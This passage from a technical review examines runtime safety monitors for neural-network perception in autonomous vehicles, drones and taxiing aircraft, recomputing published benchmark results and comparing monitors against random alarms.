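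This simple scoring assumes that every alarm leads to safety. In the general form, the safety gain can be negative because an alarm may itself create danger, for instance by making a car brake hard on a motorway. The simple scoring also counts no availability cost for a justified alarm, although the vehicle still goes into its fallback. The share of images that trigger the fallback is the sum of safety gain and availability cost, or 30% for the delivery vehicle.

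### The fuzzy monitor's benchmark

Salvi and colleagues compared the fuzzy monitor with a decision tree, a neural network, a simple statistical classifier called naive Bayes, and a monitor that raised alarms at random. All the learned monitors used the same training images. In one test, a failure was any missed object:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain + hazard |
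|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2018 | 0.1942 | 0.2357 | 0.396 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.1846 | 0.2902 | 0.2082 | 0.475 |
| Decision tree | 0.1935 | 0.2209 | 0.2064 | 0.414 |
| Neural network | 0.0327 | 0.4422 | 0.0497 | 0.475 |
| Fuzzy | 0.0175 | 0.3968 | 0.0145 | 0.414 |

In the other test, only hazardous misses counted, meaning a failure to detect a stopped car in a marked region ahead of the vehicle:

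| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain + hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.4311 | 0.0038 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.3906 | 0.0057 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.3956 | 0.0049 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.7686 | 0.0057 |
| Fuzzy | 0.0 | 0.0050 | 0.0320 | 0.0050 |

The paper's tables show that the fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms but had the lowest safety gain in both tests. For hazardous misses, its gain was zero and its residual hazard was the highest of the five. These results support the abstract's claim that the monitor maintained availability, but not its claim that the monitor increased safety more than existing ones.

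Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to running the monitor inside the ODD, where the detector should be reliable and a monitor has little to add. This explanation is reasonable for hazardous misses, which occurred in about half a percent of images. It does not fit the other test, in which the detector missed at least one object in more than 40% of images, so there was plenty for a monitor to catch.

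The sums in the last columns should be equal, but they range from 0.396 to 0.475 in one table and from 0.0038 to 0.0057 in the other. Inconsistent denominators would explain most of this variation. Multiplying the fuzzy monitor's results for any missed object by 2,626, the size of the validation set, gives almost exactly whole numbers: 46 failures caught, 1,042 missed and 38 false alarms. The naive Bayes results give whole numbers when multiplied by 2,291, which is 87% of 2,626: 423 caught, 665 missed and 477 false alarms. On these counts, both monitors have the same total of 1,088 failures. The decision tree's results give the same total when multiplied by 2,626, as do the neural network's when multiplied by 2,291. In the test on hazardous misses, the same denominators give 13 failures for all four learned monitors.

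The random monitor's results correspond to 1,149 alarms in one test and 1,136 in the other, close to half of 2,291 and far from half of 2,626. The team therefore very probably tested every monitor on the 2,291 images inside the ODD but divided some of the counts by 2,626. This leaves one discrepancy, since the random monitor's results imply 1,040 failures and 10 hazardous ones. If every count is divided by 2,291, the fuzzy monitor's residual hazard for any missed object rises to 0.455, the highest in that table too.

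### Comparing a monitor with chance

Any monitor can reduce its availability cost by raising fewer alarms. Suppose a detector fails on a share e of images, and a monitor raises alarms at random on a share q. On average its results will be

- Safety gain = qe
- Residual hazard = (1 − q)e
- Availability cost = q(1 − e)

If q is small, the availability cost is small too, even though the monitor knows nothing. A fair comparison therefore uses a random monitor with the same alarm rate. The one in the benchmark raised alarms on half of the images, while the fuzzy monitor did so on 3.7%. The recovered counts allow the fairer comparison:

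| Monitor | Alarms, any miss | Caught, of 1,088 | Expected by chance | Alarms, hazardous misses | Caught, of 13 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 900 | 423 | 427 | 900 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Decision tree | 1,050 | 508 | 499 | 1,042 | 3 | 5.9 |
| Neural network | 189 | 75 | 90 | 1,772 | 11 | 10.1 |
| Fuzzy | 84 | 46 | 40 | 84 | 0 | 0.5 |

None of the monitors was clearly better than chance. The fuzzy monitor came closest when any miss counted, but 84 random alarms would do at least as well about one time in ten. The neural network's high safety gain for hazardous misses came from raising alarms on 77% of images. For comparison, the delivery-vehicle rule raises alarms on 30% of images and catches 96 of 110 misses, while random alarms at the same rate would be expected to catch 33.

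One possible reason is that an image counted as a failure if the detector missed any object in it. A busy street may contain many small, distant cars, and whether the detector misses one of them could depend much more on what is in the scene than on the weather or the light. The ODD had also excluded some conditions before the test, perhaps including those in which the attributes would have been most informative. The benchmark shows that these eight attributes provided very little information about this detector's misses within this ODD, but it does not show that rules about operating conditions fail in general.

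Naive Bayes and the decision tree did about as well as the random monitor. Salvi and colleagues took this as partial confirmation of an earlier finding that monitors which check a network's inputs may be no better than random. That finding comes from *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), which tested three monitors, one each for a network's inputs, internal activity and outputs. None was more accurate than a random monitor. But all three relied on the classifier's training data, and the paper contrasts such monitors with ones based on explicit safety rules. It did not test readable rules about weather or light.

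That benchmark also used different test data, with 79 datasets built to cover unfamiliar classes, noise, severe sensor faults, changes such as altered brightness, and deliberately misleading images. It measured separately whether the monitor recognised an unfamiliar image and whether its alarm prevented a wrong classification. An alarm on an unfamiliar image that the network classifies correctly counts as a success on the first measure but as a false alarm on the second.

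The alarm rate matters even for monitors that catch many errors. In a study of aircraft landing, Dario and colleagues used the same three measures for a small YOLOv5 network that failed on about 20% of images. Checks on the ODD, on unfamiliar inputs and on the network's outputs together rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If that cost is again a share of all images, the monitors raised alarms on roughly 40% of them, and random alarms at that rate would have caught 40% of the errors. On artificially corrupted images, the network failed more often, but the check for unfamiliar inputs left little residual hazard. The measured performance of a monitor therefore depends heavily on the kinds of failure in the test set.

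### Rules for finding people from the air

In *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI*, Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues (2025) at CNR and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) derived if-then rules that predict whether a neural network will perform well or badly at finding people in drone images. They did this partly because European aviation guidance requires some monitoring of a learned component's inputs. The team used 1,924 images from PeopleOnGrass, a public dataset of people in mostly grassy areas, taken from altitudes of 4 to 70 metres, and cropped each image to a square and halved its width and height to save computation. They then measured attributes of the images, recorded whether the network had performed well or badly, and trained a rule learner to predict performance from the attributes.

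The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Reliability Assessment Methods for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Narteni, 2025), describes how the team prepared and checked the rules. To help choose the attributes, they used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If two attributes carry nearly the same information, a rule learner may pick either one because of small variations in the data, so dropping one makes the rules more stable. The team tried three learners: a decision tree, the Logic Learning Machine, and skope-rules, which extracts rules from many trees and keeps the best. The conference paper presents rules from the Logic Learning Machine, which set ranges for the attributes and so describe regions, unlike the single points in the driving study's ODD.

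The team used a chi-squared test to check whether each rule was related to the outcome at all. The test compares the observed counts O with the counts E that would be expected if the rule and the outcome were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

In the delivery-vehicle example, 14 of the 700 people in images that satisfied the rule were missed, whereas 77 would be expected if the rule were irrelevant. Summed over all four cells, the chi-squared statistic is 193. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so this rule passes easily. The fuzzy monitor's recovered counts for any missed object give only 1.8, so it would fail. But with enough images, even a rule that barely reduces the failure rate will pass. The test also needs fresh data, as a confidence bound does.

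Narteni and colleagues then used the rules to filter out images on which they expected the detector to perform badly. According to the abstract, this improved both precision (the share of the detector's boxes that contain a person) and recall (the share of people it finds). The value of this improvement depends on how many images the rules reject. In the delivery-vehicle example, filtering removes 30% of the images and raises recall from 89% to 98% on the rest. If everyone in a rejected image counts as not found, recall falls to 69%. For a search-and-rescue drone, the 69% figure might matter more, unless a person looks at the rejected images.

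In her thesis, Narteni calls the results preliminary. The rules come from a learned model too, so their errors carry over into the monitor. She also asks what to conclude if rules learned from synthetic images disagree with rules learned from real ones. The rules from synthetic images might be wrong, or they might describe plausible causes of failure that are missing from the real data.

### Making failures by degrading images

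Real failures are often scarce, especially in bad weather, so many teams create them by altering good images. In an example from the aerial study, the detector finds everyone in a photograph but misses a person on the left in a darkened, noisy copy. The people have not moved, so the original labels still apply to the copy.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, made this into a seven-step procedure and tried it on a network that reads speed-limit signs. They chose two effects, haze and blur. To add haze of strength ε, they mixed each pixel value x with a haze colour C:

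x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

For haze, ε = 0 leaves the image unchanged and ε = 1 leaves only the haze colour. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. After inspecting the results, the researchers reduced the maximum strengths to 0.8 for haze and 0.6 for blur to keep the images realistic. Five levels of each effect gave 25 combinations, and applying each combination to 4,110 images produced 102,750 images.

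The network read 98% of the original signs correctly. The team measured its accuracy on each of the 25 degraded datasets and assigned a response to each:

| Accuracy on the dataset | Vehicle's response | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

They then trained a monitor to predict an image's category. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "drive normally". The monitor was itself a neural network, so nobody can read its logic.

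Two features of the test make 92% a favourable estimate. The team shuffled the degraded images before splitting them, so versions of the same sign could appear in both the training and the test data. The test also used only the 25 combinations of haze and blur that the monitor had seen in training, so its behaviour at other strengths is unknown. Because the category applies to a whole dataset, the network may misread up to 30% of signs in those conditions even when "drive normally" is the correct answer. The thresholds were examples, and Vardal and colleagues stress that the thresholds used in practice should come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle.

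The same data could train a readable rule set, but the rules would need to use something the vehicle can measure, and a camera does not measure ε. Contrast can serve as a substitute if the haze is uniform, because the formula then multiplies it by 1 − ε. An image with a contrast of 40 in clear air has a contrast of 20 at ε = 0.5, so the delivery-vehicle rule, which requires at least 20, would raise an alarm in any thicker haze. However, a dull scene in clear air can also have low contrast, and the rule could not distinguish it from a hazy one.

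Real haze thickens with distance, so it hides a far-off pedestrian long before it affects the nearby kerb, but the formula treats every pixel alike. Vardal and colleagues recognise that real disturbances are uneven and that realistic cases would need more effects. Each added effect multiplies the number of datasets. Four effects at five levels each would give 625 datasets and about 2.6 million images from the same 4,110 originals.

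*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes ALONSO, a method that edits the weather in fixed road scenes to test whether perception meets a minimum F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. ALONSO repeatedly picks the combination of conditions whose test should remove the most uncertainty about which combinations meet this requirement. This favours accuracy near the threshold, where a small error in the estimate can reverse the verdict.

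The result is a fitted surface, which is harder to read than a list of rules. But it predicts, for any untested combination of weather conditions, whether the detector meets the requirement and how far away the nearest boundary is. An engineer could use that boundary to choose the intervals for an ODD, but could not choose them from the two excluded points in the driving study.

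## Rules about a network's internal activity, tested on recorded data

In the driving study, monitors that used weather, light and scene did no better than random alarms. A rule can instead use the network's internal activity. A decision tree can split on the values of hidden units (neurons), just as it splits on brightness or contrast.

### How Prophecy learns a rule

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool from NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University that extracts rules of this kind. To predict when a network is right, it works as follows:

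1. It runs the trained network on labelled inputs and records the value of every neuron in one layer, usually one near the output.
2. It labels each input by whether the network's answer was right or wrong.
3. It grows a decision tree that predicts this label from the neuron values.
4. It keeps the paths that end in pure leaves, which contain only right answers or only wrong ones. Each path becomes a rule.
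5. It tests the rules on held-out data.

For some rules, a solver then tries to prove that the prediction always holds.

One of the tool's examples is a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. A rule from its second-to-last layer has seven conditions, two of which are redundant. The other five give:

*If neuron 1 is at most −1.73, neuron 2 is at most 5.02, neuron 4 is above 0.7, neuron 5 is above −3.6 and neuron 7 is at most 3.86, then the network will misread the digit.*

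Studies of these rules report precision, which is 100% minus the rule error, and recall, which is coverage measured among the cases that the rule is meant to find. Gopinath and colleagues give three examples for the digit network:

| Prediction | Conditions | Training images covered | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network correctly reads a 2 | 15 | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
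| The network correctly reads a 5 | 12 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| The network misreads the digit | 7 | 54 | 80% | 30% |

All three rules necessarily had 100% precision on the training data because the tool keeps only pure leaves, so the test figures are more informative. The third rule's 80% on the test data is impressive because misreadings are rare. The 54 training images it matched were half of all those that the network misread. However, it missed 70% of the misreadings in the test data.

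### What the solver proves

A test shows how often a rule held on a sample, but Prophecy can also try to prove that a rule holds for every input in a region. It uses Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to search for a counterexample, such as an image that satisfies the rule for 5 but makes the network answer 3. If Marabou shows that no counterexample exists for any of the nine other digits, it has proved the rule.

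The solver searches only part of the region where the rule applies. Prophecy first collects the training images that satisfy the rule and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and of each neuron in the layer. The solver then searches within these ranges. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the ranges, first by fixing the neuron values to those of one training image and then by fixing the pixels too. The last attempt always succeeds, but it covers only that image. An engineer who reads that a rule is "proved" therefore needs to know which attempt succeeded.

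The solver verified the rule for the digit 5 on the first attempt, in 15 seconds. That rule uses the network's last layer, which has only ten neurons, so the solver had little left to analyse between the rule's conditions and the network's answer. The rule for 2 uses the second-to-last layer. The solver ruled out confusion with the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the process took 20 minutes.

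Even the successful proof covers only some of the cases that satisfy the rule. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 but allows neuron 9 to reach 2,664. If each of the ten neurons holds the score for one digit, as is usual, an image could satisfy every condition and still be classified as a 9. The proof must therefore depend on the box's narrower ranges, and a monitor that relied on the proof would have to check those ranges as well as the rule.

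The proof also does not show that the network's answer is right. If a badly written 3 falls inside the box, the network is guaranteed to classify it as a 5. Gopinath and colleagues faced this limit with a network that estimates the noise of an aerofoil. They could not supply the true noise level for every input, so they used the solver to check a weaker property, that the estimates stay close to the range seen in training.

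### Correct, incorrect or uncertain

To monitor a network in operation, Prophecy grows a tree at each of several layers. Each tree predicts whether the network is right or wrong on a new input, and the majority decides between the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". A tie gives "uncertain", which a cautious system would also treat as an alarm. The 2025 version can query the stored trees directly instead of searching a list of rules, which reduced checking time by about 70% on average.

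This speeds up the monitor but makes its verdicts harder to review. To find out why the monitor raised an alarm, an engineer has to follow one path through each tree and then count the votes.

### The CLIP test

Gopinath and colleagues also tried the method on CLIP, a large OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They asked it to tell cars from trucks and recorded 263,168 internal values for each of 497 images, 400 that it had classified correctly and 97 that it had got wrong. Prophecy extracted its rules in 81 seconds. The main rule for right answers had six conditions, and the one for wrong answers had three:

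*If neuron 139445 is at most −1.788, neuron 100732 is above 0.415 and neuron 72927 is above −1.138, then CLIP's answer is wrong.*

On the test images, precision fell from 100% to 67% for the "right" rule and to 36% for the "wrong" rule. The paper doesn't give the base rates, but the reported recalls imply that the test set contained 100 right answers and 49 wrong ones:

| Rule | Test images covered | Prediction true | Precision | Base rate |
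|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is right | 103 | 69 | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| CLIP is wrong | 11 | 4 | 36.4% | 32.9% |

Both rules did about as well as picking images at random, so these figures provide no evidence that the rules predict CLIP's mistakes, though Gopinath and colleagues see potential in them. With about 750 neurons available for every training image, the tree could easily find thresholds that separated right answers from wrong ones by chance.

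The rules' precision also depends on the share of images that CLIP gets wrong. CLIP was right on 98% of the full collection of 5,173 images, but the team included far more errors in its sample than would occur naturally. With the same hit and false-alarm rates on the full collection, the "right" rule would have a precision of 98%, which would look excellent in an assurance case but is no higher than CLIP's accuracy without any rule. Only about 2% of the "wrong" rule's alarms would be justified.

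In a second experiment, the team divided the images into four groups, by whether they showed a car or a truck and whether CLIP had classified them correctly. The rules for correctly classified cars and for correctly classified trucks each had a test precision of 59%, against a base rate of 34%. But a rule could achieve this just by distinguishing cars from trucks. A rule that selected every car and no trucks, regardless of whether CLIP was correct, would have a precision of 70% for "correctly classified car".

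### Prophecy against two other monitors

In a larger and more informative test, *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared Prophecy with two other monitors that examine a network's internals. SelfChecker estimates, at each layer, which class an input most resembles, and raises an alarm if the estimates from most layers differ from the network's final answer. DeepInfer uses the network's weights to work backwards from an acceptable output to conditions on the input, and raises an alarm when an input violates too many of them. Two of the study's four authors also develop Prophecy.

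The team used 29 small networks trained on tables of data about bank customers, credit, house prices and diabetes, and one image network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They first tried to reproduce the published results of the two other tools. SelfChecker's results on CIFAR-10 were almost the same. DeepInfer's matched for house prices and diabetes but not for bank customers or credit, partly because its scripts contained precomputed values and lacked a branch of code. The team gave up on a second set of DeepInfer results, in which the counts of right and wrong answers seemed to be reversed. The team had to modify SelfChecker to run it on tables and DeepInfer to run it on images, while Prophecy ran on both.

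To compare the monitors, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for a random one. If C is the number of failures caught, M the missed failures, F the false alarms and Q the right answers without an alarm, then

MCC = (CQ − FM) / √((C + F)(C + M)(Q + F)(Q + M))

The delivery-vehicle rule scores 0.44. On the tables, Pinconschi and colleagues report averages of 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy, and conclude that DeepInfer performed best on average.

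Their own counts contradict this ranking. The image network was right on 8,045 of 10,000 test images, so F and Q must add up to 8,045 for every monitor. For Prophecy and DeepInfer, they do so only if the columns for caught failures and false alarms have been swapped. The same holds for the networks trained on tables. With the columns exchanged, the image results are:

| Monitor | Failures caught, of 1,955 | False alarms, of 8,045 | MCC as published | MCC recomputed |
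|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,244 | 207 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepInfer | 1,492 | 3,938 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 186 | 91 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 1,423 | 1,511 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

On the tabular data, the recomputed average is about 0.21 for Prophecy and −0.05 for DeepInfer, so DeepInfer does no better than chance. SelfChecker's results on this data cannot be corrected in the same way, because its counts imply 538 failures for each of the twelve bank networks, while most of those networks had about 200.

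In the corrected figures, Prophecy's 277 alarms on the images caught 186 failures, where random alarms would have caught about 54. It still missed 90% of failures, probably because the network was so accurate on the training images that the tree had few mistakes to learn from. When the team balanced the training data between right and wrong answers, Prophecy caught 73% of failures but raised false alarms on 19% of right answers. SelfChecker caught 64% of failures with false alarms on under 3% of right answers, but it has no readable rules and took 1,353 seconds to check the test images, compared with 26 for Prophecy.

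### Whether a person can read these rules

Prophecy's rules are transparent in the narrow sense that anyone can read the conditions and check by hand that the monitor applied them correctly. But a safety engineer also wants to know whether a rule makes sense, and can't tell from "neuron 139445 is at most −1.788". The engineer can judge a brightness threshold, knowing why a camera struggles in poor light, and can guess where else the problem might occur.

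CLIP divides an image into 256 patches and keeps 1,024 values for each, plus another 1,024 for the image as a whole. If the recorded list follows the usual order, neuron 139445 is one of the values for a patch near the centre of the image. Its position doesn't show what it responds to, and by that layer CLIP has mixed in information from the other patches.

The choice of neurons can also be arbitrary. Pinconschi and colleagues found that Prophecy's results changed between runs until they fixed the random seed of the tree learner. If several neurons separate the training data equally well, the tree may use any of them, so a neuron's appearance in a rule does not establish that it is a cause.

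### Tying neurons to features that people recognise

Feature-guided analysis tries to link neuron values to features of the image, such as a shadow or a pedestrian. It uses the same kind of tree, but the labels record whether the feature is present, not whether the network was right. A resulting rule might be "if these three neurons lie in these ranges, there is a shadow on the runway". Engineers can then count the network's errors on images with and without shadows and write a reliability rule in terms of shadows.

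The method's developers first tried it on TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line while taxiing. Other researchers have used Prophecy rules as guards for the same task. TaxiNet did badly on images with shadows or dark skid marks, a weakness that an engineer can understand and act on. The developers also tried the method on YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detector for driving.

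Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, set out to replicate these experiments. The TaxiNet data belong to Boeing, and the original team had not released its code or its retrained detector, so they rewrote the method and applied it to handwritten digits and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma. The averages for the best rule per feature were:

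| Images | Test precision | Test recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runways (original study) | 77% | 62% | 3.5 |
| Streets (original study) | 74% | 32% | 18.1 |
| Digits (replication) | 99.6% | 60% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma (replication) | 99.4% | 46% | 14.0 |

The street rules carry information. The rule for "pedestrian present" had a precision of 70% and the rule for "pedestrian absent" had 77%. These cannot both be base rates, because they add up to more than 100%. But the first rule found only 35% of the images with pedestrians, so it would be a poor basis for a monitor. Some runway rules came from very few images. The rule for "no skid marks" covered five training images and was wrong every time it applied in the test.

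Formica and colleagues take their higher precision as support for using the method more widely, including in safety-critical systems, but their test was easier. The features they tested were the classes that the networks had learned to recognise, or combinations of them, such as "line" for the digits 1, 4 and 7. A network trained to recognise a 7 must represent 7s somewhere near its output, whereas a network that steers an aircraft need not represent shadows. They also kept only the lymphoma images that a network had classified with a score above 95%, which removed the doubtful cases.

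Their results also give a reason to doubt that neurons group images as people do. They tried every combination of two to four digits. The ten easiest to capture in one rule included "1 and 6" but not "6 and 9", which they had expected to do better because 6 and 9 look alike.

Low recall was the main weakness in all these experiments. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues addressed it in a follow-up, *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), by joining several rules for the same feature with "or". With ten rules per feature, average recall on the digits rose from 60% to 85%, while precision fell from 99.7% to 98.8%. The rules' error rate therefore rose about fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.2%. They call the loss of precision negligible, but an assurance case would have to account for it.

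The longer rules are also harder to read. The average number of conditions rose from about 20 to just under 200, and to about 780 when the team aimed for 95% recall on the training data. But on one of the lymphoma networks, 55 conditions were enough for 99% recall, so how long the rules need to be depends heavily on the network.

### After retraining

Engineers often retrain a network on new data, which changes its weights. Neuron 139445 may then respond to something else, or to the same thing on a different scale, making the old threshold meaningless. The monitor would keep producing verdicts, with no sign that its rules no longer fit. A rule about brightness still makes sense after retraining, although the team has to count failures again for the new network.

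Formica and colleagues measured part of this effect. They took seven versions of a digit network and five of a lymphoma network, each trained on a different part of the data, and extracted new rules for each version. Average precision varied by at most 2.3 percentage points between versions of the same network. Average recall on the test data varied much more, from 75% to 85% for the digits and from 67% to 90% for lymphoma.

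The study did not test rules extracted from one version of the network on another version, so it doesn't show how quickly old rules fail. But even newly extracted rules may cover far fewer cases than the old ones did. A team that relies on such rules would therefore have to extract them again after each retraining, calibrate them on fresh data, and repeat any proofs.

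## Evidence from simulation, probabilistic models and flight tests

The tests on recorded data scored monitors on one image at a time, but a vehicle acts on its images, and each action changes what the camera records next. Suppose the delivery vehicle's camera runs at 30 frames per second and its detector misses a person in 30 of 1,000 frames, a miss rate of 3%. If the misses are scattered, the vehicle brakes a fraction of a second late at worst, but at the same miss rate, 30 consecutive misses would let it drive towards the person for a full second without detecting them.

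An alarm helps only if the fallback works. Braking needs distance and handing over to a person takes time, so even an accurate alarm can come too late. To find out whether a monitor makes a vehicle safer, a team has to model or test the whole loop of camera, network, monitor, controller and vehicle.

### A confusion matrix in place of the camera and the network

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network, which estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A controller uses the two estimates to turn left, turn right or go straight on. The researchers calculated the probability of the aircraft leaving the taxiway, which means being more than 8 metres from the centre line, and of it turning by more than 35 degrees, after which it would be hard to manoeuvre.

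They could not analyse every possible image, so they replaced the camera and the network with confusion matrices. A confusion matrix is a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true state. The team sorted positions into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and headings into three, then counted TaxiNet's answers on 11,108 labelled images. For heading, the results were:

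| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The system then becomes a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. At each step, the chain draws estimates of position and heading from the matrices. The controller uses these estimates to choose an action, and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the next state. PRISM, a program for analysing such models, computes the total probability of all paths that end in failure.

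The shortest path off the taxiway takes three moves. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller wrongly turns right with probability 26.6%, mostly because the network misclassifies "straight" as "left". The aircraft is now right of centre and heading right. With probability 19.9%, the controller goes straight on instead of correcting, which takes the aircraft to the far right. There, the controller again fails to correct with probability 17.2%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability of the whole path is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%.

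One error can also make the next more likely if it moves the aircraft to a position where TaxiNet is less accurate. TaxiNet's overall accuracy for position was 62%, but it was 84% for images taken on the centre line and only 25% for those taken far to the left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the training mainly used scenarios in which the aircraft follows the centre line.

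### What the guard caught

The team then added a guard made of Prophecy rules, which use the values of TaxiNet's neurons to predict that an estimate will be badly wrong. They learned the rules from a separate set of 5,554 images and kept only those that matched many images. One rule has eight conditions and matched 755 images, all of which TaxiNet got wrong. If a new image satisfies any of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another.

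Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the guard. Among these, the share with the right heading class was 76%, up from 70%. Subtracting one published matrix from the other shows what the guard rejected:

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading class right | 840 | 6,935 | 7,775 |
| Heading class wrong | 1,143 | 2,190 | 3,333 |
| Total | 1,983 | 9,125 | 11,108 |

The guard caught 34% of the heading errors, almost twice as many as random rejections at the same rate would have. But 42% of the rejected images had the right heading class. For position, the guard caught only about a quarter of the errors, and accuracy rose from 62% to 66%.

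These figures may understate how well the rules detected the errors they were trained to detect. The team trained the rules to treat an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, but the matrices only record whether the estimate fell in the right class. An estimate can be 6 degrees off and still be in the right class, or 1 degree off and just across a class boundary. Some of the 840 rejections may therefore have been correct by the training criterion.

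### From fewer errors to fewer failures

The published transition probabilities give these results for nine steering moves:

| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Turning too far | 8.6% | 4.0% |

The guard roughly halved the total probability of failure, although the share of heading errors fell only from 30% to 24%. This is partly because it was better at catching the most dangerous errors, which a score that counts all errors equally would not show. If the aircraft is heading right and the network outputs "left", the controller may turn it further right. TaxiNet made this mistake on 211 images, and the guard caught 135 of them (64%).

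In this model, a guard that rejected images at random would not change the failure probabilities, because the replacement images would be no better on average, so the improvement must come from the rules. A failure rate of 8% in nine moves would be intolerable for a real aircraft, but the model moves the aircraft in coarse jumps between a few positions and headings. This makes the model more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often an aircraft would leave the taxiway.

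### When taking another image does not help

When the guard rejects an image, the fallback is to take another, up to ten times, and then abort. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but glare from low sun in the first image will probably still be present in the tenth. If a tenth of rejections had such a persistent cause, the probability of ten in a row would be about 1.8%, half a million times higher.

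Persistent glare could also make failures more likely. The 0.9% for the three-move path treats each error as an independent draw from the matrix. If a single cause produced all three errors, the path's probability could be as high as 17%, the probability of the least likely error. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes independent images from a fixed distribution, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future research.

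False alarms also do almost no harm in the model, because the aircraft's position does not change while the camera tries again, whereas a real aircraft keeps rolling. The model uses one rejection rate for every state, although the guard rejected 21% of images when the aircraft was heading straight and only 5% when it was heading left. The researchers note that separate rates would be more precise.

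Because the matrices come from a finite sample, the team also computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. They could do this for only three moves, because the calculation for longer runs exceeded their two-hour limit. To keep the calculation manageable, they left out errors that had never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but by the zero-failure formula the true rate could still be 0.14%. In the one case where they could include such errors, the intervals hardly changed.

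### Learning a monitor in a driving simulator

A driving simulator can represent continuous movement, successive images that resemble each other, and a fallback that acts on the vehicle. It also labels the data automatically, because it records where every object is. The monitor has to predict from onboard measurements alone whether the vehicle will soon break a safety requirement, such as avoiding collisions.

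Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis, tested a variant of a method developed by Hazem Torfah and others. It works in a loop:

1. Scenic, a language for describing random scenes, generates many simulated drives.
2. A program cuts each drive into short windows and labels each window by whether the car has collided a fixed time later.
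3. A learning algorithm grows a decision tree that predicts the label from the on-board measurements.
4. The tree runs as a monitor in new simulated drives, a step known as conformance testing. Windows on which it is wrong, called counterexamples, join the training data, and the loop returns to step 3.

Cluitmans ran 50 rounds of 2,000 new drives each, in which the monitored car had to avoid a parked car. The tree had to predict a collision one second ahead from five time steps of data: the distance from each front corner to the parked car, the closing speed at each corner and the steering angle. The car braked after an alarm, so the test measured the collisions that still occurred with the monitor in place.

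In the simplest scenario, the tree also received a measurement of whether the two cars were in the same lane, which by design determined whether they would crash. A single check was enough to prevent every collision, so the result mainly confirmed that the method worked as intended.

In the second scenario, without the lane measurement, the collision rate fell to almost zero after about 20 rounds, while the alarm rate stayed roughly constant. At about the same time, the tree suddenly grew by around 70 nodes, and it ended with 213. Every remaining collision followed a missing or late alarm, so braking prevented a collision whenever the alarm came a full second ahead.

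The monitor did less well in the third scenario, in which the car pulled out from behind the parked car. Collisions were rare, but in some later rounds the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every drive. It balanced collisions and alarms better in the early rounds, so adding counterexamples did not steadily improve it. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the tree had adapted too closely to the collisions in its training data.

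Braking also makes false alarms hard to count. Once the car has stopped, nobody knows whether it would have crashed, so an alarm that prevented a collision looks the same as an unnecessary one. Replaying the same drive without the monitor would show whether the car crashed, but braking changed the sequence of random numbers that determined the later scenes. Cluitmans therefore reported the share of drives with any alarm, whether justified or false.

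### Votes among trees and rules about time

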